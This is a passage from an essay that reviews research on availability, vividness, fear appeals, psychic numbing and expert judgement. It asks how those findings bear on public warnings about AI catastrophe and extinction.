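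Carroll explained the effect by availability, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. FORRT's *Availability*, a record of replications, lists one successful repeat of the original research. In that repeat, about 2,900 people overestimated how often certain letters begin a word compared with how often they come third. This result supports Carroll's explanation but doesn't test whether imagining an election changes anyone's forecast.

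If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, an event that is hard to picture should seem less likely after they try. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 with an invented disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and tiredness, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) reported that people believe more in an imagined future event if it fits what they know about their own lives. Fallout shelters and burning cities were easy to picture in 1960, when many people remembered the Second World War. An AI that negotiates a sham peace treaty is much harder to picture, and describing it at length may make some readers more sceptical.

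### Is vivid writing more persuasive?

A description is vivid if it is concrete, emotional or easy to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies and found very little evidence that vividness makes messages more persuasive. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes a description of the effect as "weak if existent at all".

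Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and did find an effect. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary, and intentions by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen person who got the vivid message would be more favourable than one who got the plain message about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Without a few extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

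Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect but didn't give the numbers. They checked whether journals had favoured positive results and thought this unlikely, though the evidence for it fell just short of statistical significance. About four-fifths of the experiments used students, and many of the messages were advertisements. Vividness also changed attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, so it may be less persuasive in writing about extinction.

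Vivid writing can also backfire. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) argued in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that its effect depends on whether the information people have in mind is favourable. For example, a vivid story about a robot uprising might make the danger seem sillier by reminding readers of *The Terminator*.

In another experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants judged a vivid message more persuasive than a plain one, but it didn't change their own attitudes any more than the plain one did. This may help explain why people worry so much about vivid stories. Critics of *The Day After* may have made a similar mistake when they predicted hysteria, since surveys afterwards found that the film had hardly changed opinions about nuclear weapons.

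Traci Freling and colleagues combined 61 studies in 2020 and found that stories persuade people more than statistics do when they are emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat to their health, and less when they aren't. Either could be more persuasive in warnings about AI, depending on whether readers think the threat is real.

### Fear, with or without something to do

In 1953, in the first well-known experiment on frightening messages, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students one of three lectures on dental care. The most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least, with a net improvement of 8%, compared with 36% for the mildest. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified. Frightened people may stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the speaker, or avoid the subject and play down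 the threat. Kahn would have been familiar with all of these reactions, and his critics often attacked him instead of his figures.

Later research has mostly contradicted the result about teeth. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. The effect was about twice as large, 0.43 instead of 0.21, when the message also described something effective people could do. It was also larger for one-time actions, such as getting screened for a disease, than for repeated ones.

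*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* sets out the most common explanation for this, which is that a threat leaves people with two problems, the danger and their own fear. If they believe a remedy works and that they can carry it out, they deal with the danger. Otherwise they deal with the fear by avoiding the message or deciding that it is exaggerated.

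Researchers still disagree about how well frightening messages work in practice. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think they work only in very rare cases, while supporters cite their effects on attitudes and behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between a tetanus flipchart with a frightening message and one without.

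A warning about AI is unusually hard to fit to this pattern. Someone who hears about tetanus can get an injection, but someone who reads that AI could kill everyone within a decade can at best write to a politician or join a protest, and has little reason to think either will work. The theory would predict something close to Emily Forlini's complaint that Jacob Coxon had given people nothing to do. *AI 2040* does offer a remedy, but governments would have to carry it out. Nobody knows whether telling citizens about a treaty they can vote for only indirectly has the same effect as offering them a vaccine.

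### One victim and millions

Paul Slovic, who worked on the car experiment, has spent much of his career studying psychic numbing, the dulling of feeling by large numbers. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked people to judge a plan that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought the plan more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion saved, which was 41% in the small camp and 2% in the large one.

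In another experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to donate to a children's charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and a third group who read both gave $1.43. If the result holds, an author who adds a victim's story to a casualty table can't expect the full benefit of both.

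But the result may not be right. When Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no sign that the identified child attracted more money. An earlier meta-analysis had found only a tiny effect, a correlation of about 0.05. People still find it hard to feel the difference between 2 million deaths and 20 million, but the evidence that describing one victim helps is weaker than many campaigners believe.

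For warnings about AI, it matters more whether people feel the difference between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Only about 23% thought the step from 80% to everybody was a larger loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share was about half among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that humanity would have a very long and much better future if it avoided extinction. A few sentences about what extinction would prevent changed people's answers far more than the vivid messages in Blondé and Girandola's experiments did. But the last version also changed the scenario by making the lost future more valuable.

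*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, by Slovic and his co-authors, found that numbing and other mental shortcuts increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Slovic and Lin (2020) had already written that people showed little sign of changing how they think since Einstein called for it after Hiroshima. In a New Yorker article that Bunk reposted, Herbert Lin, a security policy researcher, complained of hearing people say, "In this option, only two million people die". More than sixty years earlier, Kahn had also used the word "only" to describe two million deaths.

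In October 2026, Slovic and Lin applied the idea to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that current systems could help to start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and burying leaders in information during a crisis. They base this argument on the earlier research, not a new experiment. It suggests a limit to the usual defence of detail, since extra information may reduce a president's understanding when there are only ten minutes to decide.

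### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Critics such as Lennard say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

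That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other things. But reading a few headlines is very different from hearing the same warning for years, and newspapers have limited front-page space and legislators have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unsettled. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

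Critics who say that extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms need to show more than that institutions neglect those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. For example, even if talk of extinction has brought AI companies more investment, critics still have to show that the investment distracted anyone from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test these steps. Testing them would require records of what legislators and funders did before and after a warning spread, and even those records wouldn't rule out other causes.

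Stories can also widen the range of harms people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants read a story about medical AI, others read and discussed one, and a control group did neither. All of them then listed possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 kinds. In the control group, three kinds made up 79% of the answers: damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more kinds:

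| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 2.33 | 5 |
| Story only | 2.93 | 8 |
| Story and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. Political harms and violence helped by technology came up only in the group that discussed the story. Discussing it seems to have added more than reading it did. But the measure counts a far-fetched harm the same as a likely one, so it doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. The stories were also about medicine, and a story in which everyone dies might narrow people's attention instead.

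### Do the results apply to experts?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes on a short text. Experts deliberate more slowly and usually know something about the subject, but that knowledge protects them less than one might hope. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists about the symptoms of patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical symptom and an unusual one as more probable than the unusual one alone. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake about Linda when they could compare both statements.

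The researchers also discussed the errors with 24 other physicians, who were surprised and dismayed and didn't defend their answers. This is encouraging for deliberation, because it means experts can recognise the mistake once somebody points it out. But a committee that reads a single detailed scenario needs somebody to do that, because it has no plain version to compare with the detailed one. The forecasters in Istanbul were in the same position.

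Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages may help people avoid judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many men out of 100 had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one, about 25% made this error, compared with 65% when they asked for percentages. But a count can also make a danger feel greater. In 2000 Slovic and his colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. The risk was the same, but the count seems to have made the clinicians picture 20 violent people.

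The findings on persuasion are harder to apply to experts. An average taken from students reading advertisements is weak evidence of how a physicist would respond to a casualty estimate, especially a physicist like Peierls who could check the assumptions. Experts also have a reputation to defend, which might make them more careful or more stubborn. The tournament on threats to humanity can't show how detail affects experts, because the organisers didn't give some participants detailed scenarios and others a bare list of outcomes. Nobody seems to have run that experiment with AI researchers or officials, although it would need only two versions of a document like *AI 2027* and a question about the outcome they share.
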